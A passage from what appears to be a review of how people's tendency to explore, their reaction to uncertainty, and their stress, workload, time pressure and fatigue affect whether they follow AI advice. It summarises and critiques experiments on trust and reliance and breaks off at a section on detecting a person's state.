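People also differ in how readily they try something unfamiliar. A diner who always orders the same dish is exploiting what she knows, while one who tries something new each time is exploring. People might prefer an AI system that shares their tendency to explore or exploit, and Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) tested this with 587 people in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*.

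Participants played games in which they opened one of ten boxes 70 times. Each box had its own average number of points, but the points varied from one opening to the next. After three games without advice, some participants played three more alone. The rest received a suggestion from an algorithm before every choice. The algorithm gave each box a score and recommended the box with the highest:

score = estimated points + φ × uncertainty of the estimate

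Here φ (the Greek letter phi) sets how attractive the algorithm finds uncertainty. Say that one box has an estimate of 58 and an uncertainty of 2, because the player has opened it many times. Another has an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 7, because the player has opened it only once. The researchers used three values of φ:

| Algorithm | φ | Score of familiar box | Score of unfamiliar box | Recommends |
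|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 0.4 | 58.8 | 52.8 | Familiar |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 60.8 | 59.8 | Familiar |
| Exploratory | 3.3 | 64.6 | 73.1 | Unfamiliar |

In simulations, the exploitative and exploratory algorithms both averaged about 61 points, and the balanced one averaged 62. Participants' choices matched the exploitative algorithm's suggestion about 57 times out of 70, the balanced one's 54 times, and the exploratory one's 35 times. Participants also rated the exploratory algorithm as less helpful.

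An exploitative algorithm often suggests a box that the player would have opened anyway, so counting how often choices match suggestions exaggerates its influence. Bao and colleagues therefore used the first three games to estimate each participant's taste for exploring. They then estimated how much a suggestion raised the chance of opening a box beyond what that taste would predict. The suggestions had the most influence on people who explored more than their algorithm did. Having tastes similar to the algorithm's did not make people more willing to follow it. The researchers suggest that people took consistent advice as a sign of expertise.

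Practice could account for some of this influence. Participants who never received advice switched boxes 32 times per game in the first half of the experiment and 22 times in the second. The estimate was based on the assumption that people's taste for exploring had not changed, so it may include some reduction in switching that came from practice rather than from following an algorithm that seldom switched.

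People's taste for exploring was fairly consistent within the session. Among people without advice, the correlation between the two halves of the session was 0.74, although this does not show whether the taste would last for months. It was measured directly from choices with money at stake, rather than with a questionnaire.

If a player refused to open an unfamiliar box, the exploratory algorithm learned nothing about that box and kept recommending exploration. Its advice would then seem more erratic than it was to a player who disliked exploring. The same researchers later reported that people were reluctant to follow exploratory advice whether or not they had ignored the recommendation before, so this feedback cannot fully explain their reluctance (Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues, 2025).

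Matching an algorithm to each user's taste would therefore do little to increase acceptance. Steadier advice would increase it more, but might keep people from discovering better options. Danwitz and colleagues warn that when people follow only the familiar suggestions, the algorithm reinforces what they already do.

### When the advice states its uncertainty

An AI system can give a single number or add a range, such as "45 points, with a 75% chance of between 30 and 60". If people dislike uncertainty, the range should make them less likely to follow the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. The advice came from a statistical model in ten studies and from a human in two.

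Most of the studies were about American sport. Participants predicted scores, saw the adviser's predictions with or without a range, and then chose which prediction to submit for a possible bonus. In the largest study, 3,842 people chose the model's prediction over their own 30.4% of the time without a range and 33.1% with one. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it included a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The typical increase in the ten sports studies was about 3 percentage points.

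The range had about the same effect when the researchers replaced good advice with random advice, so it did not help people tell the two apart. Even with a range, people usually kept their own forecasts, although the model was more accurate on average in every study designed to give good advice.

Gaertig and Simmons give two possible reasons why ranges persuade people. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may seem more credible. A range also lets people check their own estimate. For example, someone who has predicted 70 points will see that this is well outside a range of 30 to 60.

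*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) offers similar evidence from 190 people who estimated apartment rents with help from a model. Their answers were closer to the model's when they saw how likely different rents were than when they saw a single figure. People with and without relevant expertise also gave answers more similar to each other's after seeing the model's predictions, whether or not these included the uncertainty.

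Holstein and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that people relied less on AI advice as its uncertainty increased. However, everyone in their experiments saw a range, and the researchers varied its width. Adding a range to a bare number can make advice more persuasive even if a wide range is less persuasive than a narrow one.

In the first of two experiments, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI system's price range for each, and revised their estimates. The narrowest range extended 3% either side of its midpoint, and the widest 90%. The researchers used the fitted results to estimate the weight of advice, a measure of how far people move towards advice, for people whose first estimate was outside the range. It was about 0.87 with the narrowest range. With the widest, it was about 0.57 when the researchers had explained the uncertainty as chance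 variation in prices, and about 0.42 when they had explained it as a gap in the AI's knowledge.

People who are averse to ambiguity should react more strongly to a lack of knowledge than to chance, since chance has known odds. Holstein and colleagues conclude that participants in this experiment reacted this way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the second experiment, again with 80 people, some participants saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty for each house. They relied less on the advice as either rating rose, with no reliable difference between the two. When both ratings were very high, the average weight of advice was 0.18, and at least half of the final estimates were unchanged.

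Relying less on the wide ranges was often sensible, because in the first experiment the researchers placed the middle of each range further from the true price when the uncertainty was greater. With an uncertainty of 40%, for instance, the middle was about 30% too high or too low.

People also used the range to check their first estimates, as Gaertig and Simmons had suggested. At a typical level of uncertainty, people whose estimate was outside the range moved about 70% of the way to its middle, compared with about 30% for those whose estimate was inside. A very wide range will contain almost anyone's first guess, so people may feel reassured about a poor estimate when the width of the range should make them doubt both the AI and themselves.

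### Differences between people, and intolerance of uncertainty

Some participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiments consistently relied on the advice more than others did. After the researchers accounted for the width of the range and whether it contained the first estimate, these differences made up about a sixth of the remaining variation in the first experiment and a quarter in the second. The researchers recorded only demographic details about participants, so they could not test whether attitudes to risk or uncertainty explained the differences.

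In July 2020, Gaertig and Simmons ran a study of forecasts of Covid-19 deaths that looked at one personal characteristic, voting intention. People who firmly intended to vote for Joe Biden had a weight of advice about 0.10 higher than those who firmly intended to vote for Donald Trump. Adding a range to the advice raised its weight by only 0.04, about equally whatever people's politics. Covid-19 was politically divisive, so the difference between the two groups of voters may not extend to advice on other subjects.

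These studies do not show how people who find uncertainty distressing respond to an uncertain recommendation. Such people might accept an AI's answer quickly to end the doubt, reject it because they can't be sure it is right, or ask for more information before deciding.

Surveys that link intolerance of uncertainty to dependence on AI are weak evidence on this question. Like the bank survey about ChatGPT, they use one set of questionnaire answers to predict another, and anxious people may score high on both. Dependence is also different from acceptance. A woman who asks a chatbot about the same symptom ten times because no answer satisfies her would score high on dependence, though she has accepted none of the answers.

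Behavioural evidence would be more useful, but there seems to be little of it, including for clinicians. Studies of doctors would be especially informative because doctors can respond to doubt by ordering another test or asking a colleague. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic system facing a rare disease might show doctors only the uncertainty that comes from its lack of knowledge, so that they consult other experts. However, the participants in their study were members of the public estimating house prices, and they did not reliably distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty due to chance.

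A better test would measure doctors' intolerance of uncertainty beforehand, randomly vary how certain the AI's diagnosis appears, and record both the final diagnosis and any further tests they order. It would also have to be large. Gaertig and Simmons' biggest study used 3,842 people to detect an effect of about 3 percentage points. If people who tolerate uncertainty and people who don't differed by that much in their response to a range, detecting the difference would take roughly four times as many people, or about 15,000. Few researchers could recruit that many doctors, so the study would need a much stronger effect or many more decisions from each doctor.

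## Stress, anxiety and workload

A paramedic may cope well with uncertainty on one call but badly on the next, when she has two patients to treat and radio messages keep interrupting her. She copes worse because she is under strain, even though her personality hasn't changed.

Strain takes several forms. *Acute stress* is a short, intense physical and mental response to a pressing demand. Psychologists often induce it by having people give a speech to expressionless judges or hold a hand in ice-cold water. *State anxiety* is a feeling of tension and unease at a particular moment. Studies of automation usually measure it with statements such as "I feel tense" rather than inducing it. *Mental workload* is how much of a person's limited attention and memory a task uses. Experimenters raise it by making the task harder or adding a second one. *Time pressure* comes from the situation, usually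 a deadline or an on-screen countdown.

Stress, anxiety and workload often occur together, but they don't have to. A waiter can remember six orders without feeling anxious, and a plane passenger with nothing to do can be terrified.

### What strain could change

Strain may leave people with less capacity to check advice, so they follow more of it. But it may also make them cling to their own judgement or miss the advice altogether, so they follow less. In interviews reported in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), professional pilots worried that an AI system would become a burden when their workload was already high. They said they would not trust it blindly, but they did not want to review every recommendation either.

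In terms of the earlier formula, people who follow more advice under strain have a lower trust threshold, τ, and those who follow less have a higher one. Strain could also reduce k, which would make decisions more haphazard. Suppose that right advice seems 70% likely to be right and wrong advice seems 50% likely, and that someone starts with a threshold of 0.60 and a k of 20:

| Effect of strain | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice |
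|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% |
| Threshold falls to 0.50 | 98% | 50% |
| Threshold rises to 0.70 | 50% | 2% |
| k falls to 5 | 62% | 38% |

An experiment can tell these effects apart only if it scores right and wrong advice separately.

A lower threshold under strain may be sensible, because people who make more mistakes when rushed have more to gain from the same advice.

### Anxiety about an automated car

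*Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) studied 47 people in a driving simulator at Ulm University. Participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and current feelings, learned about an automated driving system, and drove with it for about five minutes. They then rated their trust in it.

People with higher self-esteem trusted the system more (r = 0.37), as did those with higher self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle most tasks (r = 0.29). People who had felt more anxious beforehand trusted it less (r = −0.40). This corresponds to 16% of the variance in trust, but with 47 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.62.

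Kraus and colleagues conclude that self-esteem and self-efficacy affect trust through anxiety. On this account, people with low self-esteem feel more anxious about an unfamiliar system and therefore trust it less. The researchers estimate this indirect effect at 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.20 for self-efficacy, which would account for most of each trait's correlation with trust.

These estimates are probably too high. Each is the trait's link with anxiety multiplied by anxiety's link with trust, and using −0.41 for the second link reproduces the results for all four traits in the study. This suggests that the analysis allowed traits to affect trust only through people's feelings. A fairer test would also let self-esteem affect trust directly. When this is calculated from the published correlations, about 0.17 of the 0.37 runs through anxiety and 0.20 does not. Anxiety's link with trust shrinks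 to −0.28, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The timing of the anxiety measure also weakens the claim. Participants reported their anxiety before anyone had introduced the automated system, so they were not reacting to what they learned about it. Some may have been nervous about the simulator or something unrelated to the study.

### Anxiety about a robot

A later experiment from the same department tracked trust over a longer period. In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) introduced 28 people to a humanoid household robot, which then drove towards them twice. Participants said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable.

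Before the robot first approached, people who felt more anxious tended to trust it less (r = −0.59). Their initial anxiety correlated less strongly with their trust after the first approach (−0.36), and less strongly still after the second (−0.31). Anxiety, like a general propensity to trust machines, seems to matter most before people have seen what a machine does.

Propensity to trust correlated with initial trust (r = 0.42), and anxiety could account for about half of this correlation. However, participants reported their anxiety and initial trust at the same stage of the study, so low trust in the robot may have made them anxious. Participants with a more negative attitude to robots also trusted the robot in the study less (r = −0.47) but were no more anxious about it (r = 0.01), so anxiety is not the only reason people distrust robots.

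Anxious participants did not keep the robot further away. The correlations between anxiety and distance were 0.08 on the first approach and −0.01 on the second. Distance also doesn't measure reliance, because the robot gave no advice to accept or reject.

Both studies therefore provide better evidence about trust than about reliance, and the two may be only weakly related. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in how far participants moved towards an AI system's advice, a correlation of about 0.24. If anxiety affected reliance only by lowering trust, its correlation with reliance would be around −0.40 × 0.24 = −0.10, or 1% of the variance.

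Anxiety may also make people rely on AI more. Someone who doubts the machine may still follow it because she doubts herself more. In planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people who were less confident in their own planning asked for the AI's advice more often. People with low self-confidence could therefore trust a machine less and still rely on it more.

### Harder decisions and busier operators

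The most direct evidence on workload comes from Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in blurred or noisy images, choosing from four options. Participants had six seconds to answer alone, then saw an answer from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, and answered again. For half the images, a heatmap showed which areas had influenced the AI.

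The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of participants' brain activity to classify each decision as high or low workload. Under high workload, participants were much worse at rejecting wrong advice (odds ratio 0.10). At that ratio, someone who rejected wrong advice 80% of the time under low workload would reject it about 29% of the time under high workload. Workload did not reliably change acceptance of right advice, and the heatmaps made no reliable difference.

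People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload decisions, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload ones.

Part of the increase in overreliance comes from how the researchers counted it. If a participant's first answer and the AI's were both wrong but different, switching to the AI's answer counted as overreliance, while keeping the first answer did not count at all. Hard images produce more of these cases. Imagine someone who switches in half of all disagreements, however hard the image is, and take 20 disagreements of each kind in which the AI is wrong:

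| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 18 | 8 |
| Keeps a right answer | 9 | 4 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 10 | 10 |
| Measured rate of rejecting wrong advice | 9 of 19 (47%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The measured rate drops even though the person behaves the same way. This could explain the whole odds ratio only if first answers were right about a tenth as often under high workload, which would be worse than guessing. So some of the increase is probably real.

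It is less clear that workload caused participants to follow wrong advice. Workload was high mainly because the images were hard to recognise, so participants may have followed the advice because they could not tell what the images showed. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) similarly found, in an online experiment with 200 people, that explanations reduced overreliance on AI when decisions were easy, but that this benefit disappeared as decisions became harder.

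Experimenters can separate the effects of workload from those of ignorance by keeping people busy with other tasks. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 people ran a simulated drone mission with several tasks, one of which came with AI alerts. As workload rose, participants relied more on the alerts, especially when the AI-assisted task had low priority. They also checked a smaller share of the alerts, even though many were false. Alami and colleagues consider the extra reliance a sensible way to save effort, but not the reduced checking. The result fits the earlier finding that operators become complacent about reliable automation when they have several tasks.

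### Working against the clock

Experiments on time pressure have found opposite effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less.

In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts, most with at least 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each session, they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

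An earlier paper on the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports that average reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The researchers had also expected hurried experts to stick more to their own opinions, but they found some evidence of the reverse. When the expert and the AI erred in the same direction and the AI's estimate was 10 points from the expert's earlier one, the expert's final answer was about 6.5 points from the AI's without time pressure and 5.6 points with it.

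The 0–1 scale treats any change from the earlier estimate as a response to the AI, even a change away from the AI's estimate. If an expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and says 35%, the score is 5/(25 + 5), or 0.17, when it should be 0. Hurried estimates probably vary more between sessions, which could account for some of the rise.

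Experts abandoned right estimates for wrong ones about 7% of the time, whether or not they were under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger when time was short. AI help offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure, so the extra reliance had benefits as well as drawbacks. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less. In the driving simulator, by contrast, people with more confidence in their abilities trusted the automation more.

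Studies may disagree partly because they showed people the AI's recommendation at different points. In an experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people made a decision before seeing the recommendation, and they were more likely to switch to it when they had more time. In another experiment, people saw the recommendation at the start and seemed less likely to depart from it under time pressure. Time pressure may therefore make people stick to whichever answer they encounter first. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate from the start and had not seen their own earlier estimates for two weeks.

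Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, scored responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. They asked 302 Americans to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. Each participant decided alone, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and decided again. Every review offered a $0.50 bonus for a right answer, but for some reviews participants had to answer within 30 seconds to receive it.

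Time pressure did the most harm to participants who saw explanations written by ChatGPT. They became less likely to accept right advice and less likely to reject wrong advice. This looks more like a fall in k, with people choosing more haphazardly, than greater reliance on the AI, which alone would have led them to accept more right advice. Haduong and Smith do say that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI, and one participant reported simply going along with it. People also rushed more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30. Without explanations, time pressure had little effect on how often people accepted right advice, but they still rejected less of the wrong advice.

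Time pressure can also change how much work people hand over to AI before they have a specific recommendation to accept. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 experienced developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers counted each person's steps from screen recordings and used a language model to estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI. Someone who took 11 steps against an estimate of 20 would score (20 − 11)/20 = 0.45.

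Developers given one hour had an average AI reliance score of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those given four hours. The two groups reported almost the same mental workload (3.63 and 3.56), so people may rely on AI more when time is short without feeling more burdened, perhaps because the AI does some of the work. The scores should be read with some care, because developers with four hours could add extra work of their own, which lowers the score even if they use AI just as much.

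In a student experiment with 71 people, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) found no change in how often participants followed advice in a financial game when they were timed. The timed rounds always came second, however, so practice could have hidden an effect.

### Acute stress and emergency medicine

Few, if any, experiments seem to induce acute stress and then measure acceptance of right and wrong AI advice separately. Haduong and Smith call stress an understudied factor in decisions made with AI. Their experiment comes close, but it used only a mild stressor, a 30-second limit on judging a hotel review, and did not measure whether participants were stressed.

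They also put money at risk. For some reviews, participants lost $0.80 for each wrong answer as well as missing the bonus. On those reviews, they spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) likewise found that people deliberated longer when more depended on the result. Its participants also tended to defer more to wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

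Stress in emergencies is much more severe. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American paramedics and emergency medical technicians conducted in the summer of 2025, also reviews research suggesting that the effect of acute stress depends on how people judge their situation. Those who think they have the resources to cope may become more focused, while those who don't tend to remember less and lose track of the overall task. When LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a cardiac emergency, highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-practised checklist actions, but their communication, overall performance and later recall of the case were worse.

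In interviews, nine of the 25 clinicians spoke about how people perform under stress, and several said they fall back on their training and protocols. One described getting "tunnel vision" and missing things they would have noticed on a calmer call. Clinicians also worried that AI would be unreliable, insensitive to context or slow to use, and that it would reduce their professional autonomy. One said the AI tools some dispatch services already use ask only very basic questions.

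Interviews can't show how often these clinicians would follow an AI recommendation, but their accounts suggest that it may depend on training. A crew with tunnel vision could overlook a correct warning from an unfamiliar system, while a crew that has practised following the same system could act on a wrong warning almost automatically.

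## Fatigue and sleep loss

By six in the morning, a paramedic on a night shift may have been awake for 22 hours and treating patients for ten, at a time when her body clock promotes sleep. Any of these can tire her, and studies of "fatigue" often don't separate their effects.

*Sleep loss* can mean staying awake for a whole night (sleep deprivation) or sleeping too little for several nights (sleep restriction). *Time on task* is how long someone has been doing the same work, and it can tire even a person who slept well. *Time of day* matters because of the body clock. Van Dongen and Hursh explain in *Fatigue, Performance, Errors, and Accidents* that the drive to sleep builds up with hours awake and also rises at night, so both affect someone who works until dawn.

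### Attention and effort

Sustained attention is one of the abilities most sensitive to sleep loss, and it gets worse after a single night awake, according to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022). People react more slowly and more often miss things altogether. In one study the review cites, medical interns who worked about 85 hours a week had twice as many attentional failures as those who worked about 65.

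The effect on effort is harder to predict. Sleep loss makes tasks feel harder and reduces motivation, but people can compensate by trying harder. *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review, concludes that short-term sleep deprivation does not affect complex tasks with clear rules, apparently because people find them interesting and make an extra effort. Sleep loss still harms decisions that involve unexpected events or a change of plan. A tired person might therefore accept an AI recommendation because doing so is less work, or check it more carefully because she doesn't trust herself.

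### Knowing how accurate one is

Priya reads X-rays. She is right 90% of the time when rested and 75% of the time after a night awake, and her AI system is right 85% of the time. If she has no way to settle a disagreement with the system, she should keep her own answer when rested and take the system's when tired. But she will switch only if she knows that her accuracy has dropped.

Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, tested how sleep loss affects people's judgement of their own performance, without involving AI. They kept 91 people awake for a night and let another 91 sleep normally. The next day, everyone took five short tests of attention, memory and arithmetic on three occasions, and rated their own performance after each test.

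The sleep-deprived group rated themselves lower, with 51% of their ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68% for the rested group. They also did somewhat worse on most of the tests, so as a group they were right to rate themselves lower. Individually, people had little idea how they compared with others. Sleep-deprived participants correctly placed themselves above or below the median 55% of the time and rested participants 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. Sleep loss could hardly have made such poor judgements much worse, so the small difference does not show that people can judge themselves equally well after a night awake.

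Boardman (2022) found that people were less aware of their errors after restricted sleep but not after complete sleep deprivation. Kayser and colleagues describe a study in which people spent only four or six hours in bed each night. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then changed little, while their performance kept getting worse. Someone who has slept five hours a night all week may therefore feel fairly normal and see no reason to take more advice, whereas someone who has been up all night knows she is tired.

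To use advice well, Priya also needs to know which of her answers are doubtful, not only how often she is wrong overall. An experiment with naval operators measured this kind of self-knowledge.

### Searching for undersea threats after a night awake

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats on sonar scans of the ocean floor. They analysed data from the 36 who verifiably stayed awake for the full period of just over 24 hours. Participants could not have caffeine, nicotine or naps.

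They searched a different scan at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. Each scan contained five objects of the type they were mainly looking for and five of other types. In three of the four sessions, an automatic system drew a dashed circle around possible main targets. Participants accepted or rejected each cue, marked the objects they had found, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each person's session without cues was at either 07:00 or 18:00 on the first day.

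For security reasons, the researchers did not disclose how often the cues were right. They say only that the system marked a high proportion of the main targets, that it also marked some harmless objects, and that its behaviour stayed the same in every session. These are the results with cues:

| | First day | 00:30 | 07:00 next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1–9) | about 4 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
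| Right cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Participants found as many targets after a night awake as before it, and did so faster. They showed no sign of deferring more to the system. There is moderately strong evidence that they rejected correct cues at the same rate as before. On average they accepted fewer wrong cues, but the data fit a change in that rate and no change about equally well. Each scan had only five main targets, so one decision about a correct cue could shift a person's rate by 20 percentage points or more, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

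Their ability to judge their own answers did get worse. In pairs of one correct identification and one false alarm by the same person, the person was more confident in the correct one 75% of the time on the first day and 70% on the second morning, with ties counting as half. The drop occurred mainly because participants had become more confident in their false alarms. Operators' confidence ratings matter in practice because they help determine what the navy sends to investigate.

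Smith and colleagues attribute the decline in self-assessment and trust to fatigue, but the sessions with tired participants always came last. Participants may have trusted the system less because they had seen more of its mistakes. Ratings of familiarity with the system did not change, as Smith and colleagues point out, but a person can lose patience with false alarms without feeling more familiar with the system. Practice could also have hidden some of fatigue's harm to performance.

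The experiment also does not show that the cues protected tired operators' performance, because nobody worked without them at night. In an earlier study by the same group, operators without any cues performed well during a night awake. Even on the first day, people found 79% of the main targets both with and without cues, so they had little to gain by following the system more when they were tired.

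### Two hours of monotonous work

Researchers can study fatigue from time on task without depriving anyone of sleep. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes the same experiment more fully. The students had two main tasks, each with a recommendation from an automated aid. The easier task was to count green diamonds on a map. The harder one was to check whether the aid had correctly distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones that looked very similar. The aid was right 87% of the time for about half the students and 60% for the rest.

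The researchers made the work dull on purpose, and the students' energy and interest dropped sharply, by about 1.3 standard deviations. On the tank task, the students confirmed fewer of the aid's recommendations as time went on, particularly if their aid was unreliable. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by confirming more. Compared with how often the aid was right, the students relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. The diamond task showed no clear trend. The Big Five personality traits did not predict reliance on either task.

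Some of the drop could have come from tired students judging the tanks less accurately, rather than from a change of attitude. Suppose a student ignores the aid and judges the tanks herself. If she is right 90% of the time, she will agree with the reliable aid on 79% of images. If tiredness lowers her accuracy to 70%, she will agree on only 65%. With the unreliable aid, the same loss of accuracy would lower agreement only from 58% to 54%. Reliance fell more with the unreliable aid, so lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

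Wohleber et al. suggest that the students treated evaluating the aid as an extra task and stopped doing it as they got tired. That would explain why people who wanted to save effort relied on the aid less. But accuracy on the tank task recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the mission was almost over, so they could still do the task and had probably been making less effort earlier.

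### Checking more at four in the morning

The clearest evidence that tired people check more comes from a 2011 experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) cite it in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. In the experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system and repaired its faults. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and for half the students it also carried out the repair once they agreed. Each student worked one session by day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

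The students checked more at night. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about 23 seconds instead of 20 before ordering a repair. This difference lasted throughout the two hours they had the aid, so they showed no sign of starting out careful and later deferring to it.

The aid was right about every fault until near the end of the second session, when it made one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who encountered this error by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night. If being tired made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time, but the comparison is based on only one decision per person.

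The extra care at night took more effort, according to the students, and slowed them at a secondary task, which was to confirm a communication link. Those whose aid carried out the repairs also had more trouble at night when they had to manage without it. Because the night session combined a long time awake with the hours when the body clock makes people sleepiest, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

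These results can be reconciled with the finding that sleep loss harms decisions about unexpected events. The wrong diagnosis was unexpected, but the students did not have to anticipate it. They only had to follow a checking procedure, the kind of rule-based task that tired people can keep doing well if they try. A doctor deciding whether an AI summary of a patient's history leaves out something important has no such procedure.

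Tired people may also be slow to change how they use an aid after it fails. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment that suggests sleep deprivation makes it difficult to adapt when circumstances change. If a previously reliable AI system begins to fail, a sleep-deprived user who doesn't check each answer might take longer to notice.

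### At the end of a working day

Most people who use AI while tired have not been awake all night. Wilson and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by testing 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The operators flew a one-hour simulated mission with an aid that identified enemy vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

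The two standard questionnaires did not show reliably higher trust in the more accurate aid. Wilson and colleagues then divided the operators by how tired they said they were after the mission. Among the most tired, those with the accurate aid scored 5.0 points higher on a measure of trust than those with the inaccurate one. The gap was 1.4 points in the middle group and 0.4 among the least tired. The researchers conclude that tired operators pay more attention to a system's accuracy.

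This is weak evidence, because dividing 22 people by both fatigue and accuracy leaves fewer than four per group on average. The operators also rated their fatigue after using the aid, so a frustrating aid could have made some of them feel more tired. There was no rested group for comparison, because no operators volunteered to take part on their one free day a week. And the result concerns trust, which often differs from reliance.

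Evidence from hospitals shows that long shifts affect attention, but not necessarily every clinical skill. Kellogg, Coute and Garra found in *Diagnostic Reasoning for ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction (STEMI) Interpretation* that doctors could still recognise a serious type of heart attack on a heart tracing despite fatigue. The doctors were not using AI, so the result shows only that a tired doctor may still be able to recognise when advice is wrong.

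### Do tired people defer to machines?

Medical papers often suggest that fatigue makes people more likely to accept AI recommendations. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says people are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when the system is usually reliable and they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* likewise lists fatigue among the conditions that make complacency worse.

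The experiments with aids do not support this as a general rule. Tired people checked more in the Berlin experiment, relied less on the aid for the harder drone task, and showed no reliable change in the undersea search. In all three experiments, however, the participants' main job was to judge what the aid had found, and they had the information to do so. They also knew that researchers were recording their performance, which may have led them to try harder than they would on an ordinary night.

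The claim is more plausible for work that people consider less important. The Berlin students protected their main task at the expense of a secondary one, and busy operators in Alami and colleagues' experiment relied most on AI alerts for a low-priority task. The claim may also apply when people can hand over the work completely, since Wohleber et al. cite research in which fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on automated driving. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a report at the end of the day is making a similar choice, and may never form an opinion to compare with the answer. Chronic short sleep could also produce different results from a single night awake, because people seem less aware of its effects.

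Researchers could use hospital records to test the claim about shifts, but a rise in acceptance alone would not confirm it. If radiologists accepted 80% of an AI system's findings in their first two hours and 88% in their last two, they might be deferring to it, or they might be seeing simpler cases on which it is more often right. Researchers would need to establish which findings were correct and compare how often radiologists accepted wrong ones early and late in a shift. Comparing day and night shifts, and recording when each radiologist last slept, would help to separate the effects of long hours from those of sleep loss and time of day.

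## Detecting a person's disposition and state

A hospital could ask its radiologists how they slept, or try to estimate their fatigue automatically, for example with a camera on each workstation. Some cars already monitor drivers for fatigue. Researchers have also tried to detect trust, personality and emotion from brain activity, eye movements, choices and messages.

Most of these detectors work in the same five steps. Suppose a company wants to detect when Priya, the doctor who reads X-rays, is tired:

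1. The *signal* is the raw recording, here a video of her face.
2. The *features* are numbers calculated from the signal, such as the share of each minute that her eyes are closed.
3. The *label* is whatever the developers take as the truth. They might film 50 other doctors, ask them every five minutes how sleepy they feel, and label the sleepiest stretches "tired".
4. The *model* is a rule, learned from the labelled recordings, that connects the features to the labels.
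5. The *estimate* is the result for a new recording, such as a 70% chance that Priya is tired.

A detector learns to reproduce the labels it was trained on, so one trained on sleepiness ratings estimates how sleepy people would say they are. It could miss a doctor who feels fairly normal after a week of short nights but is making more mistakes.

### A trust sensor from brain activity and sweat

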